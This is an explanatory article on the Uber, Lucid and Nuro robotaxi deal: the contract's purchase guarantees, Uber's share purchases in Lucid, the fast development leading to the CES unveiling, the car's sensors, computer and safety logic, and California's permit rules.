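If production started in June 2027 instead of December 2026, Lucid wouldn't necessarily have broken the contract, because it promised only to use "all commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the schedule and to give prompt warning of any delay. Both purchase periods run from the start of production, so they would move too. Uber's six years would end in June 2033, and its commitment would still be 20,000 purchases. Lucid may face a penalty, since the clause on delays continues with "Any delay in" before the text is redacted.

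Suppose production has begun, and Uber and its fleet operators order 4,000 cars for 2028, but Lucid delivers 2,500 of them on time. Timely delivery is one of the conditions, so the delay could affect the guarantee in several ways. The minimum could fall by the 1,500 late cars, to 18,500. It could stay at 20,000 while Uber gets more time. Or the delay could pass some threshold that ends Uber's obligation to buy more cars. The contract's use of the word "reduce" best fits the cut to 18,500, but a reduction could in principle go to zero.

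The consequences of the delay may depend on its cause. If parts run short, Lucid has to look for another supplier and take a further step that the public copy omits. That step might concern how Lucid divides scarce cars between Uber and private buyers. A strike, a pandemic or another event beyond Lucid's control excuses it from performing for as long as the event lasts. It is unclear whether Uber's purchase deadlines would move in the meantime.

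If Lucid's lateness amounted to a material breach and Lucid didn't correct it, Uber could end the whole contract. It might well prefer not to, since it would then have to find another car and wait for someone to fit it with the Nuro Driver.

### If Lucid stops making the Gravity

The contract is unusually clear that Lucid may stop making the ordinary Gravity whenever it likes and may then stop making the robotaxi version too. Lucid must give Uber notice, but it blacked out the required length. If Uber asks, Lucid must also negotiate in good faith about continuing production for a while.

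Suppose Uber has bought 7,000 cars when the notice arrives, the negotiations fail, and Uber buys another 2,000 before production ends. When it ends, Article 7 becomes void for both companies, and Uber doesn't have to buy the remaining 11,000. Uber probably has no claim for damages either, because Lucid has the right to stop production. Uber would be left with 9,000 discontinued cars and, outside the warranty, a right to buy whatever spare parts Lucid still had available.

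The release applies only if Uber has not met the guarantee and does not expect to meet it in time. If Uber had already bought 19,500 cars and could reasonably expect to buy 500 more before the end, it would therefore have to complete its purchases.

Lucid's exclusivity promises are also in Article 7, so they would end with the guarantee. If Lucid lost interest in the Gravity, it could give up Uber's remaining purchases and, at least under this contract, work with Uber's competitors. The only visible obstacles are the notice period and the good-faith negotiations. So for most of the six years, the guarantee protects Lucid if Uber changes its mind much better than it protects Uber if Lucid does.

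### If Uber buys a different Lucid

In July 2025, Uber and Lucid agreed to negotiate over another vehicle. Uber could use it to replace up to half of the Gravitys if the companies completed some step, presumably signing a contract, within a certain time. They signed one on April 14, 2026, the same day Uber agreed to invest more in Lucid.

The second contract, in the version Lucid filed, requires Uber and its fleet operators to buy at least 25,000 robotaxis based on Lucid's cheaper midsize car within six years of the start of that car's production. The companies are targeting late 2028 for the start of production. Each midsize robotaxi that Uber buys within the Gravity's six-year period removes one Gravity from the second block of 10,000 but doesn't affect the first block.

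If both cars start on schedule, the Gravity's period runs from late 2026 to late 2032 and the midsize car's from late 2028 to late 2034, so they overlap for four years. If Uber spread its midsize purchases evenly, it would buy about 4,200 a year and pass 10,000 in 2031, in time to cancel the whole second block. If the midsize car arrived two years late, Uber would have bought only about 8,300 by late 2032 at the same pace, and would still have to buy about 1,700 Gravitys on top of the first 10,000.

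The wording could cause trouble because the guarantee counts purchases by Uber "and/or" its fleet operators, but the substitution rule mentions only midsize cars "purchased by Uber". Under a strict reading, a midsize car bought by a fleet operator would not count in place of a Gravity. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because it would undermine the arrangement in any city where Uber relies on operators to own the cars.

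### From 20,000 to at least 35,000

Lucid (2026) announced that Uber would increase its "purchase commitment" to at least 35,000 vehicles, a stronger phrase than the previous year's "aims to deploy". This total is lower than the two guarantees' sum of 45,000 because it assumes Uber will replace as many Gravitys as it can. The true minimum depends on how many midsize cars Uber buys before the Gravity's six years end. The table assumes Lucid meets all the conditions and no other reduction applies.

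| Midsize cars bought within the Gravity's six years | Gravitys Uber must buy | Midsize cars Uber must buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 10,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| 6,000 | 14,000 | 25,000 | 39,000 |
| None | 20,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 |

The rise from 20,000 to 35,000 vehicles is a 75% increase, but all of the growth is in the midsize car. Uber's minimum for the Gravity remains 10,000, and the second 10,000 is now likely to disappear. That could suit Uber, since a cheaper car makes it easier to recover the cost of each robotaxi. But most of Lucid's promised sales now depend on a vehicle that won't enter production until late 2028 at the earliest.

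The new guarantee is larger than the old one, and its terms differ. It doesn't require Uber to buy a block of vehicles early, so the unredacted text would let Uber buy most of the 25,000 near the end of the six years. It also has the extra condition on foreign permits. Less was settled with Nuro at signing, because Lucid got extra time (it redacted how much) to conclude the integration agreement that the Gravity contract had required at the outset.

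Lucid otherwise kept the freedom it had before. It may end production of the ordinary midsize car at its discretion, and the commitment for 25,000 can then lapse in the same way as the guarantee for the Gravity. Lucid also made a new promise not to take a certain action for a period after midsize production starts, but it redacted the description of that action.

Uber and Lucid have revised the second contract. BamSEC, an index of securities filings, lists a one-page "Amendment #1" that Lucid attached to a quarterly report, so some of the April terms may no longer be current.

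## Uber's investments in Lucid and Nuro

On July 16, 2025, the day Uber signed the robotaxi contract, one of its subsidiaries signed a second contract to buy $300 million of stock from Lucid. Lucid issued new shares for the sale, so the money went to the company, which could spend it before it had any robotaxis to sell. Uber received a small stake in Lucid and must pay separately for every car it orders.

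The second contract, the Subscription Agreement, is in the same filing as the Vehicle Production Agreement but has no redactions. None of its clauses credits the $300 million against the price of the cars. The Vehicle Production Agreement could contain such a credit, since Lucid redacted its prices, but Lucid's summary of the two contracts doesn't mention one.

Lucid said it would spend the money on "non-recurring engineering costs" for the Gravity Plus, meaning the one-time work of designing a product and preparing to build it, and on general corporate purposes. The latter can include almost anything, and the Subscription Agreement doesn't reserve any of the money for the robotaxi. The investment equals about a quarter of the $1.21 billion Lucid spent on research and development in 2025.

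### The price of the shares

Uber bought its Lucid shares through SMB Holding Corporation, a wholly owned subsidiary run from Uber's San Francisco headquarters. SMB and Lucid set the price by averaging the stock's daily volume-weighted average prices, which weight each trade by the number of shares, over the thirty trading days before the vehicle contract was due to be signed. The result was $2.1874 a share, which gave SMB 137,151,217 shares.

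A thirty-day average limits how much one unusual day can affect the price. The period also ended before the companies announced the robotaxi program, so Uber didn't have to pay for any rise in the stock that its order might cause.

These figures don't match later ones because Lucid carried out a one-for-ten reverse split on August 29, 2025, replacing every ten shares with one. The split reduced the number of shares and raised the price of each, but didn't change the value of anyone's holding. SMB's allotment became 13,715,121 shares. At $300 million, that is about $21.87 a share, ten times the original price.

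### From signing to closing

Uber committed to the purchase at signing, but no money or shares changed hands until the closing. Electrek (2026) dates the closing to September 2025, and the announcement came on September 4, seven weeks after the signing. Before the deal could close, the companies had to complete any required antitrust review. Lucid also had to keep its Nasdaq listing, and its business could not seriously deteriorate. A fall in Lucid's share price alone would not have let Uber withdraw or pay less.

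Before the share purchase closed, either company could have canceled it if the vehicle contract had ended. After the closing, the purchase no longer depends on that contract. If Lucid stops making the Gravity in 2028, for example, Uber keeps its shares and Lucid keeps the $300 million.

Under this contract, Lucid could also have asked a New York court to order Uber to complete the purchase if Uber had refused to close. That was a stronger remedy than the money Lucid could win in a dispute over the cars.

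SMB and Lucid amended the Subscription Agreement on September 2, 2025. Lucid's lawyers mention the amendment in a February 2026 legal opinion but don't describe it. It may only have adjusted the share count for the reverse split four days earlier, since the final number is a tenth of the original, rounded down.

### Eighteen months without selling

Uber may not sell the shares for 18 months after the closing, until about March 2027, unless Lucid consents. It also may not pledge them as collateral, bet against Lucid's stock or otherwise pass the risk of a fall in the share price to someone else. There are narrow exceptions, such as transfers within Uber's group and a takeover of Lucid that its board has approved. Because of the ban on hedging, Uber bore the whole of the later fall in the share price.

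Lucid has since registered Uber's shares for resale, as it had promised in the Subscription Agreement. Registration prepares the shares for a public sale at some later date. It is not a sign that Uber is selling its stake, and the 18-month restriction still applies.

Uber got little say in how Lucid is run. The Subscription Agreement gives it no seat on Lucid's board, no veto over major decisions and no right to buy shares in later issues to maintain its percentage stake. Uber's influence comes mainly from being a large customer, with half the seats on the steering committee for the robotaxi.

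### More money in April 2026

Along with the contract for the midsize robotaxi, Lucid (2026) announced that Uber would invest another $200 million, bringing its total to $500 million. Uber received 24,038,462 new shares at about $8.32 each, 62% less than it had paid the first time. It therefore got 75% more shares than it had for its first $300 million. The new shares have their own 18-month restriction, which runs until about October 2027.

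Lucid says this second payment is for designing and developing the midsize robotaxi. That purpose is narrower than the one it gave in 2025, which also included general corporate spending.

Uber's investment was the smallest part of a funding package that Lucid (2026) put at about $1.05 billion. The package also included $300 million from a stock offering and $550 million from an affiliate of Lucid's majority owner, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

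The Saudi fund got much better protection than Uber did. It bought convertible preferred stock, which works partly like a loan and partly like a share. Lucid adds a return of 9% a year, compounded quarterly, to the fund's claim instead of paying it in cash. The fund can exchange the preferred stock for ordinary shares at an initial price of $10.816, 30% above the price Uber paid. It can make that exchange if Lucid's stock does well, or keep the preferred stock and its growing claim if the stock does badly.

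Uber's ordinary shares carry no such return. If Lucid is liquidated, lenders are paid first, then preferred shareholders, and ordinary shareholders divide whatever remains. Lucid's older preferred stock already had a claim of about $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, before the fund added its $550 million. Uber would probably recover little or nothing in a liquidation.

### Uber owns less than 11.5%

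Uber's *Schedule 13G* (2026), the ownership report that a large passive investor files with the US securities regulator, reports a holding of 37,753,583 shares, or 11.52% of Lucid's common stock. The share count is right, since it equals the two purchases combined, but the percentage is too high for the period after the April fundraising.

Uber calculated its stake using the 327,684,243 shares that Lucid had in February 2026, a count that excluded Uber's 24 million new shares and those from the stock offering. By April 29, Lucid had 390,256,808 shares, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), which makes Uber's stake about 9.7%. Lucid's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the following quarter lists 394,070,176 shares on July 29, or about 9.6% for Uber. Uber owned about 4.2% before the April purchase.

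Electrek repeated the 11.5% figure and described Uber's original position as undisclosed, though Lucid had published the exact number of shares in July 2025.

Uber's stake could shrink further, to about 8.5%, if the Saudi fund converted all the preferred stock it bought in April and nothing else changed. By June 30, 2026, that stock was convertible into about 51.7 million ordinary shares. In the same ownership report, Uber certified that it does not hold its shares to change or influence control of Lucid, which is consistent with its lack of a board seat.

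### What the shares are worth now

Lucid's stock touched $3.10 on October 19, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid (LCID) Falls to $3.10, a New 52-Week Low* (2026). At that price, Uber's first purchase was worth $42.5 million, a loss of about $257 million, or 86%. These figures adjust for the reverse split, without which the change from the original $2.19 to $3.10 would look like a profit.

| Purchase | Shares | Paid per share | Total paid | Value at $3.10 | Change |
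|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2025 | 13,715,121 | $21.87 | $300 million | $42.5 million | −86% |
| Signed April 2026 | 24,038,462 | $8.32 | $200 million | $74.5 million | −63% |
| Both | 37,753,583 | $13.24 | $500 million | $117.0 million | −77% |

The stock has since fallen further. McIntyre (2026) reported on November 17 that it had lost 25% in five days and 74% since the start of the year. The five-day fall followed quarterly results in which Lucid (2026) said it had cut its cash consumption by 30%. Each further $1 drop in the share price reduces the value of Uber's stake by about $38 million.

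These are paper losses, and Uber can't yet sell its Lucid shares without Lucid's permission. The losses are also modest for a company of Uber's size. In *Note 2* to its accounts, Uber values its investments at $9.18 billion, including $1.25 billion of stock in Aurora, the company that took over its self-driving unit. The $383 million loss on Lucid is about 4% of that $9.18 billion. The greater risk to Uber is that Lucid's weakness could disrupt its supply of cars.

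### The investment in Nuro

Much less is public about Uber's investment in Nuro. In July 2025, the companies announced that Uber planned "multi-hundred-million dollar investments in both Nuro and Lucid". Lucid's filing then gave the amount, price and terms of Uber's investment in Lucid. Nuro is a private company and doesn't have to publish such contracts, so there is no comparable document for Uber's investment in it.

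The best guide to the size of Uber's stake in Nuro is Nuro's $6 billion valuation in its April 2025 fundraising. If that valuation included Uber's money, a hypothetical investment of $300 million would give Uber 5% of Nuro, and $500 million would give it a little over 8%. Uber might have negotiated a different valuation, or bought stock with extra rights, as the Saudi fund did at Lucid.

The timing is also unclear. The companies wrote in the announcement that Uber "plans to make" the investments, which would allow it to pay in stages as Nuro reaches agreed milestones. Investors often stage payments this way when a technology is unproven. The companies gave no milestones for Nuro and no dates or amounts for later payments in the announcement, so the planned total may be well above what Uber has paid so far.

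*Note 2* in Uber's accounts has a separate line for its stake in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi but groups its other private shareholdings together. That group grew by $847 million between the two dates in the table, from $608 million to $1,455 million. The increase could include a large payment to Nuro, but it could also come from other purchases or from higher valuations of Uber's existing holdings.

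Press reports have also mentioned a seat for Uber on Nuro's board, though the July 2025 announcement does not mention one. A seat would be useful to Uber because it can't question Nuro directly through the steering committee. A director would see Nuro's finances and plans but would have to act in Nuro's interest, even when Uber preferred otherwise.

### Is Uber paying for its own order?

Lucid is using money from Uber to develop cars that it will sell to Uber. Because Uber is helping to pay for this work, its order is arguably weak evidence of demand for the Gravity. Uber invested $300 million when it promised to buy 20,000 cars, or $15,000 per car. It invested another $200 million when it raised the minimum by 15,000 cars, or about $13,300 for each additional car.

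Lucid had a harder time getting evidence of demand than raising money, and Uber's order is weaker evidence than an ordinary buyer's because Uber is less independent. Uber had a reason to want Lucid's share price to rise, and it had agreed on a price for its Lucid shares before announcing the order.

The objection is partly wrong, however. In the best-known kind of circular deal, a supplier invests in its customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products, so the supplier's own cash comes back as sales. Here the customer, Uber, invests in the supplier, Lucid, and the cash stays with Lucid. Lucid can't count the sale of its shares as revenue, and Uber or its fleet operators have to find new money for the cars. At the ordinary Gravity's starting price of about $80,000, 20,000 cars would cost $1.6 billion, more than five times Uber's first investment.

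Uber also had little chance of profiting from a brief jump in the stock, since it had agreed to hold its shares for 18 months. So far it has lost most of the money it invested.

Lucid has to design a version of the Gravity for one buyer, and much of that work would be worthless if Uber lost interest, so it makes commercial sense for Uber to share the development costs. For the same reason, carmakers often pay for the special tools their suppliers need to make a part. Uber could have paid Lucid an engineering fee, but it would have owned nothing afterward. Buying shares gave it a chance to recover the money if Lucid succeeded. Lucid's other shareholders bore part of the cost, because their stakes in the company shrank slightly.

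The companies also defend the investment by saying it gives them common interests. When Lucid (2025) reported that the $300 million purchase was complete, it described the result as "strengthening alignment around shared goals". Both companies do want Lucid to survive, since Uber would lose its shares and its supply of cars if Lucid went bankrupt. Their interests align much less on the price of a car. Uber still has a strong reason to bargain, because if it negotiates $1,000 off each car, it saves $1,000 as a customer and loses at most about $96 as the owner of 9.6% of Lucid.

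The common interest may also end before the contract does. Uber can sell its first block of shares from about March 2027. If production starts in late 2026 as planned, the purchase period will still have more than five and a half years left at that point.

Sharing the engineering costs is therefore reasonable, but the order is still weak evidence that anyone else wants the cars. An order from a robotaxi company with no stake in Lucid would be stronger evidence, but Lucid may not be free to accept one for some time, depending on what it promised Uber in the redacted exclusivity clause.

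## From contract to CES in under six months

Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced the robotaxi program on July 17, 2025. Lucid delivered the first test cars in September, and Nuro's software began driving them on public roads in December, with safety operators at the wheel. The companies unveiled the car on January 5, 2026, 172 days after the announcement, at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas.

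The companies went from contract to CES in under six months using a car that was already on sale, the Lucid Gravity, and they had started work on the robotaxi before July. Carmakers usually need several years to take a new car from first design to finished model.

### The head start

On the day of the announcement, Lucid and its partners said a first prototype was already driving itself on a closed circuit at Nuro's Las Vegas proving grounds. Nuro co-founder Dave Ferguson said in an interview for *Uber to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Lucid and Nuro* that it had taken seven weeks to develop, so the engineers must have started by about the end of May. The companies needed at least 221 days from then, or a little over seven months, to reach CES.

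Some of the planning was probably done even earlier. Uber and Lucid signed the Vehicle Production Agreement on July 16 and attached Nuro's specifications for converting the Gravity, Uber's list of modifications, and a production and delivery schedule. Lucid blacked out the contents of all three, so outsiders can't tell how detailed they were, but the companies had evidently agreed on a first version of the design before they announced anything.

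The earliest date in the contract is February 16, 2024, when Uber and Lucid signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement, which companies sign before they share confidential plans. The two companies were therefore in contact at least 17 months before the robotaxi contract and almost 23 months before CES. The agreement doesn't prove that they were already discussing a robotaxi, since they could have been talking about cars for Uber's human drivers. Nuro wasn't a party to it and didn't offer its system for passenger cars until September 2024.

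Nuro also had most of its equipment ready. It had already designed the Nuro Driver around Nvidia's computing hardware when it began licensing the system in September 2024. Nuro (2025) presented a new, flatter sensor arrangement on June 18, 2025, 29 days before the robotaxi announcement.

The two public events were 172 days apart, or about half a year, but that doesn't include the earlier work of developing the car and the driving system. In that time the companies combined the two and began testing the result. Developing either one from scratch would have taken much longer.

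### Why the work went quickly

Ferguson gave much of the credit for the seven-week prototype to Lucid, which had designed its cars to be capable of Level 3 automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a highway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Because that can take several seconds, the car must be able to stay under control after a fault. It also needs steering and brakes that a computer can operate. A Level 4 car needs the same things, but it cannot rely on a person to take over.

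Ferguson had a reason to praise a new partner, but the early prototype supports the point. Lucid's interim chief executive, Winterhoff, described the Gravity's electronics as a "fully redundant zonal architecture". In a zonal design, each set of wiring and controllers serves an area of the car, such as the front left corner, rather than a single function. The announcement mentions redundant electrical and control systems, but the companies didn't list which parts have backups. Steering and braking are the most important, and a car designed for Level 3 very likely has backups for both.

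Test cars were also easy to get, because Lucid was already making the Gravity. According to an Uber statement in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025), the test fleet was to grow to more than a hundred cars within months. Lucid built 3,891 cars of all models in the third quarter of 2025, so a hundred Gravitys equaled less than two and a half days of its output. A company with a new design would have had to build each of those cars largely by hand.

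The robotaxi is also still a car that a person can drive. The contract makes Lucid responsible for the permits needed for a human to drive it on public roads, so it must have a steering wheel and pedals. Nuro could test it the usual way, with someone in the driver's seat, and Lucid probably doesn't need the kind of federal exemption that Nuro needed for its second delivery vehicle.

Lucid's plan to fit the self-driving hardware on its own assembly line probably did little to speed up the work before CES. McDee (2025) traced the first car in the test fleet from the factory in Casa Grande, Arizona, to Lucid's headquarters in Newark, California, where a team from Nuro added the sensors. On November 25, Lucid (2025) still described installation on the line as a future step in preparing for the commercial launch.

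Fitting sensors to finished cars is a sensible way to build a hundred robotaxis but would be a poor way to build 20,000, or about 64 a week over six years. Workers would have to take apart new cars to run cables, and small differences in how they mounted a sensor could change what it detects. The assembly line therefore matters mainly for the next stage of the program.

Loading the software last helped because Nuro could keep changing it while Lucid built the cars. A car built in September can run software that Nuro finishes in December, so Lucid only had to wait for Nuro to finish the list of parts and where they go.

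### How the work overlapped

The companies haven't published a full schedule, so the table combines what they and the press have reported. Entries in italics are inferences about work that probably happened that month, because a later step depended on it.

| Month | Lucid | Nuro | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Signs the contract with Uber; *plans the test cars* | Runs the first prototype on its Las Vegas track | Signs the contract and agrees to invest $300 million |
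| August | *Builds the first cars for the test fleet* | *Prepares sensors and software for them* | *Designs the rider screens* |
| September | Delivers the first cars | Fits the first car with sensors in Newark | Completes its investment in Lucid |
| October | *Builds more test cars* | Tests the cars on public roads with people driving | Prepares for a first launch in the Bay Area |
| November | *Prepares the assembly line for the new hardware* | *Gets the software ready for public roads* | *Tests the screens in a car* |
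| December | *Finishes the car for CES* | Starts supervised self-driving tests in the Bay Area | *Finishes the version of the screens for CES* |

People were still driving the cars in October, although a prototype had driven itself on a closed circuit in July. A circuit is much easier than a city street because Nuro chooses what happens there and can repeat it, and nobody wanders into the car's path. Nuro didn't explain the manual driving to Bloomberg, but developers commonly use it to record what the sensors detect on real streets and to check that their readings match. For example, if a camera and a lidar differ by one degree on the direction of a cyclist 200 feet away, their positions for the cyclist will be about three and a half feet apart, which could put the cyclist in the wrong lane.

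Nuro couldn't simply reuse its older recordings, because the sensors sit in different places on the Gravity than on its earlier vehicles. In July the companies said Nuro's AI model adapts quickly to new vehicles. The software was driving the Gravity on public roads about three months after the first test car arrived, which gives that claim some support. But a safety operator was supervising, and supervised driving can begin well before the software is good enough to drive alone.

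Ferguson told Axios' *Cash cab* (2025) that the three-way arrangement allows each company to do what it is "absolutely best at". It also let them work at the same time. Uber, for example, could design the menus for heated seats and music without waiting for Nuro's software. They had less room to work in parallel when one company's work depended on another's. A screen showing what the car detects needs data from Nuro, and Nuro needs a car from Lucid before it can test on the road. Uber and Lucid could settle timing problems in their monthly steering committee, but Nuro has no seat on it.

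Lucid blacked out every date in the production and delivery schedule, so outsiders can't check whether the work, including the September delivery, was on time.

### Alpha, beta, production-intent and series cars

The contract and the companies' announcements use different names for the early cars. In the contract, an "Alpha Vehicle" is a pre-production prototype of the Gravity Plus. Nuro's specifications could still change during testing, so an alpha can differ a good deal from the final car.

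A "Beta Vehicle" is a later pre-production car that Lucid builds to the intended specifications, with the self-driving hardware, to test "substantially all features" of the series car. Lucid builds series cars after the start of production. Apparently only these count toward Uber's 20,000, since both purchase periods begin on that date.

Suppose the roof sensors need a metal bracket. On an alpha, a machinist might cut it from a solid block, and the engineers might move it twice. On a beta, it would have its final shape and position, though it might come from a temporary mold. On a series car, it would come from permanent tooling, and a worker on the line would fit it the same way on every car.

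The companies called the car at CES "production-intent", a term for a car built to the design meant for series manufacture before that manufacture has begun. The contract doesn't use the term. Its closest equivalent is "Beta Vehicle", which has to work well enough to test nearly every feature. A car on a show stand can have the right shape and parts without being able to drive itself, and the companies didn't say whether this one was a beta. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, called it a prototype that would be "similar to the production version", a slightly weaker claim than the companies' own.

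The companies called their test cars "engineering prototypes". The first, which Lucid built and Nuro then fitted with sensors, was probably an alpha. Later ones could be alphas or betas. Lucid redacted the number of each from the contract, along with most of a clause about them in the section on costs and prices. Uber's figure of more than a hundred test cars is the best public guide to how many the companies planned.

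The contract's general promise that every car will meet the safety standards has an exception for alpha and beta prototypes. Lucid redacted the details, but the exception probably means Lucid doesn't have to certify them as it would a car for sale.

Under the contract, Lucid's permits were enough for driving the prototypes manually in October, but the supervised self-driving in December also required Uber or Nuro to have a permit.

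### The sensors

Lucid (2026) and its partners said the car has high-resolution cameras, lidars and radars that together give it a view in every direction. Some are in the Gravity's body, and the others are in the "halo", a low module on the roof, where they can see over many parked cars.

Each kind of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras record color and fine detail, so the software needs them to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. They judge distance less well, and darkness or low sun can blind them.

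Lidar measures distance directly by timing how long laser pulses take to return. It emits its own light, so it works at night, though fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Nuro uses both long-range and short-range lidars and has replaced traditional spinning lidars with small solid-state ones. These have fewer moving parts, which makes them more reliable and easier to manufacture. Reliability matters more in a taxi than in a private car because a taxi runs for many more hours a day.

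Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog much better than light does. It can also directly measure how fast an object is approaching. Ordinary car radar gives only a coarse picture, but Nuro's long-range imaging radars can pick out small, distant objects even in bad weather. Other radars in Nuro's design measure height and speed, which helps with fast vehicles and cross-traffic. For instance, a height measurement can show that a metal object ahead is an overhead sign rather than a stopped truck.

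Nuro's design also includes a microphone for detecting sirens and an inertial measurement unit, which records how the car accelerates and turns. The inertial unit lets the software track the car's movement briefly if other sources fail, as satellite navigation does in a tunnel. Nvidia's *Ready to Roll*, which describes an earlier plan for the system, also lists equipment for cleaning dirt off the sensors. The companies didn't mention these three features at CES, but all would be useful on the Gravity, and it probably has them.

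Nuro says on its product page that carmakers can mount the sensors in different positions on different vehicles. This flexibility made it easier to spread them around the Gravity without changing its shape much. At CES, the companies did not say how many sensors the car has or who makes them, so outsiders can't estimate what the hardware costs or how much the car could still detect if one sensor failed.

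### The computer

The sensors feed a computer based on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor, part of Nvidia's Hyperion set of automotive products. Nvidia designed the chip for the kinds of neural networks that power chatbots and other generative AI. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.) Nuro also trains its models on Nvidia processors in data centers.

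In many cars, dozens of small computers each do one job. Nuro instead uses Thor to process the sensor readings and plan the driving in one central system, so the software can compare the raw readings before interpreting them. If a camera records a vague dark shape at dusk and a radar records a weak echo from the same place, two separate computers might each discard their reading as noise, but a central one can detect that the readings match.

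The drawback of a central computer is that its failure affects everything. A driverless car needs some way to stop safely if that happens, such as a second computer or a simpler backup that can steer to the side of the road. The companies must have planned for this, since no serious safety case could leave it out, but they didn't say how at CES.

### An AI model with separate safeguards

The Nuro Driver uses what the companies call an end-to-end AI model. Older self-driving systems usually use one program to find the objects around the car, another to predict where they will go, and a third to choose a path. Each program passes on only a summary, so details can get lost. If the first program outputs only "pedestrian, 40 feet ahead", the path planner can't account for the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. An end-to-end model is trained on the whole task, from sensor readings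 to driving decisions, so it can use such details.

An end-to-end model's reasoning is hard to inspect. Engineers can't read a network with millions of adjustable numbers the way they can read a rule for stopping at red lights, and a thousand correct stops don't prove that the model will stop the next time. Nuro therefore combines the model with what the companies call "clear, verifiable safety logic", or, in the July announcement, "safeguards".

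They didn't explain how the two parts fit together. In one common arrangement, the AI model proposes a path and separate software checks it against fixed rules before the car follows it. Suppose the model proposes passing a parked van at 30 mph, and the van blocks the view beyond 70 feet. A rule might require the car to be able to stop within the distance it can see. If the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 15 feet per second each second, it needs about 87 feet to stop, so the check rejects the plan. At 25 mph it needs about 63 feet, so the check allows it.

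Engineers can verify a rule like this because it has only a few inputs. They can test every combination of speed and distance that matters, or prove mathematically that the calculation is right. They don't need to know why the model output a speed of 30 mph.

The check still depends on accurate information. If the safeguard relies on the AI model to find pedestrians and the model overlooks one, the plan will pass. The safeguard would be safer if it looked for obstacles separately, perhaps using only the lidar readings. It also helps if the rules don't depend on identifying an object correctly. Before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber's software tracked the victim but didn't recognize her as a pedestrian. A rule to slow down for any object that might enter the car's path could have helped, if Uber had allowed the car to brake hard enough.

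Strict rules can also make a car brake for harmless objects such as drifting plastic bags, which is uncomfortable for passengers and may lead other drivers to rear-end it. Nuro has to decide how often the safeguards should overrule the model, and it hasn't published figures that would show how it makes this tradeoff.

### The cabin and the rider screens

Uber designed the part of the robotaxi that passengers use. Lights on the roof halo display the rider's initials, which helps riders find the right car outside an airport or a concert, where several identical cars may be waiting. The lights also show the status of the ride from pickup to drop-off.

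Inside, touchscreens control the heated seats, temperature and music. Riders can also contact support or request that the car pull over. These two functions matter most, because there is no driver to talk to if someone feels sick or has left a bag on the curb. Pulling over can be hard because the software has to find a legal and safe place to stop, which on a bridge could be half a mile away.

Another display shows the car's planned path and its surroundings as the software detects them. Riders can see that the car is slowing for a traffic light or yielding to a pedestrian. This should make sudden movements less alarming, since a passenger who sees a cyclist on the screen will know why the car braked. But if the software fails to detect a cyclist, the screen may show an empty road.

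InsideEVs reported that the rest of the interior is mostly the same as the ordinary Gravity's. This would have saved Lucid the work of designing and testing new seats, airbags and trim. The robotaxi carries up to six passengers, while SiliconANGLE's *Uber to deploy 20,000 autonomous taxis in partnership with Lucid and Nuro* (2025) gives the Gravity's capacity as seven. The companies didn't explain the difference, but they may want to keep riders out of the driver's seat.

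### What visitors to CES couldn't see

The companies promised visitors a look at the car and its cabin, but not a ride. The car was on display for four days at a hotel, in the showcase of Nvidia, which has a larger robotaxi plan with Uber. Visitors to a display like this can see whether the sensors fit neatly and the screens are easy to use, but not how the car would handle a left turn across traffic.

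The evidence about driving had to come from the Bay Area tests, which were about a month old. Those tests used engineering prototypes, which Reuters' *Lucid, Nuro, Uber debut robotaxi ahead of launch this year* (2026) distinguished from the production-intent car at the show. The companies didn't publish how many miles the prototypes had driven, how often the safety operators had taken over, or any part of the safety case.

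The design shown at CES could still change, because Lucid expected to start production later in 2026, "pending final validation". If tests revealed a blind spot beside a rear wheel, for example, Lucid would have to move or add a sensor.

The companies also gave no range for the robotaxi. The 450 miles in the July announcement is the official estimate for the ordinary Gravity, without the drag of a roof module or the power draw of a self-driving computer. Axios attributed the figure to "a larger battery" in the robotaxi version, but the companies announced no such battery. If the sensors and computer used one kilowatt, they would consume 12 kilowatt-hours over a twelve-hour shift, enough to drive a car like the Gravity roughly 40 miles. That loss would be tolerable, but the car would spend more time charging.

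In August 2025, John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, told Axios that announcing partnerships and business plans before the technology is safe "puts the cart way ahead of the horse". Waymo is Nuro's strongest competitor, but his criticism is fair when applied to CES. By January the companies had made real progress in putting the car together, but had publicly shown much less progress in proving that it could drive safely by itself.

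Uber may not be allowed to publish the evidence, because the legible text of the contract forbids it from sharing information about how the alphas and betas perform with anyone except Nuro.

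## From supervised tests to paid driverless rides

On November 24, 2026, the companies announced that Gravitys had begun driving on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. Uber's customers can't ride in them yet. At CES the companies were aiming to carry customers before the end of 2026, but they now expect to open the service in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). The program needs permits from two California agencies before Uber can charge for driverless rides, and it appears to hold only some of them.

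### What California requires

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them.

*California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the DMV's three permit steps: testing with a safety operator, testing with no driver, and deployment, which means operating outside a testing program. In the fall of 2026, the California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies that could test with a safety operator, but only six that could test without one and four with deployment permits.

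The DMV adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. Most manufacturers must now log at least 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety operator before they may test without one. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the 50,000-mile minimum applies at each phase, that companies must submit a structured safety case, and that some provisions take effect later than others. Fifty thousand miles is roughly what an American driver covers in four years, which is too little driving to reveal much about rare, serious crashes.

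The safety case may be the more useful requirement for this program, because the readable part of Uber's contract with Lucid doesn't require Nuro to finish one before the cars carry passengers.

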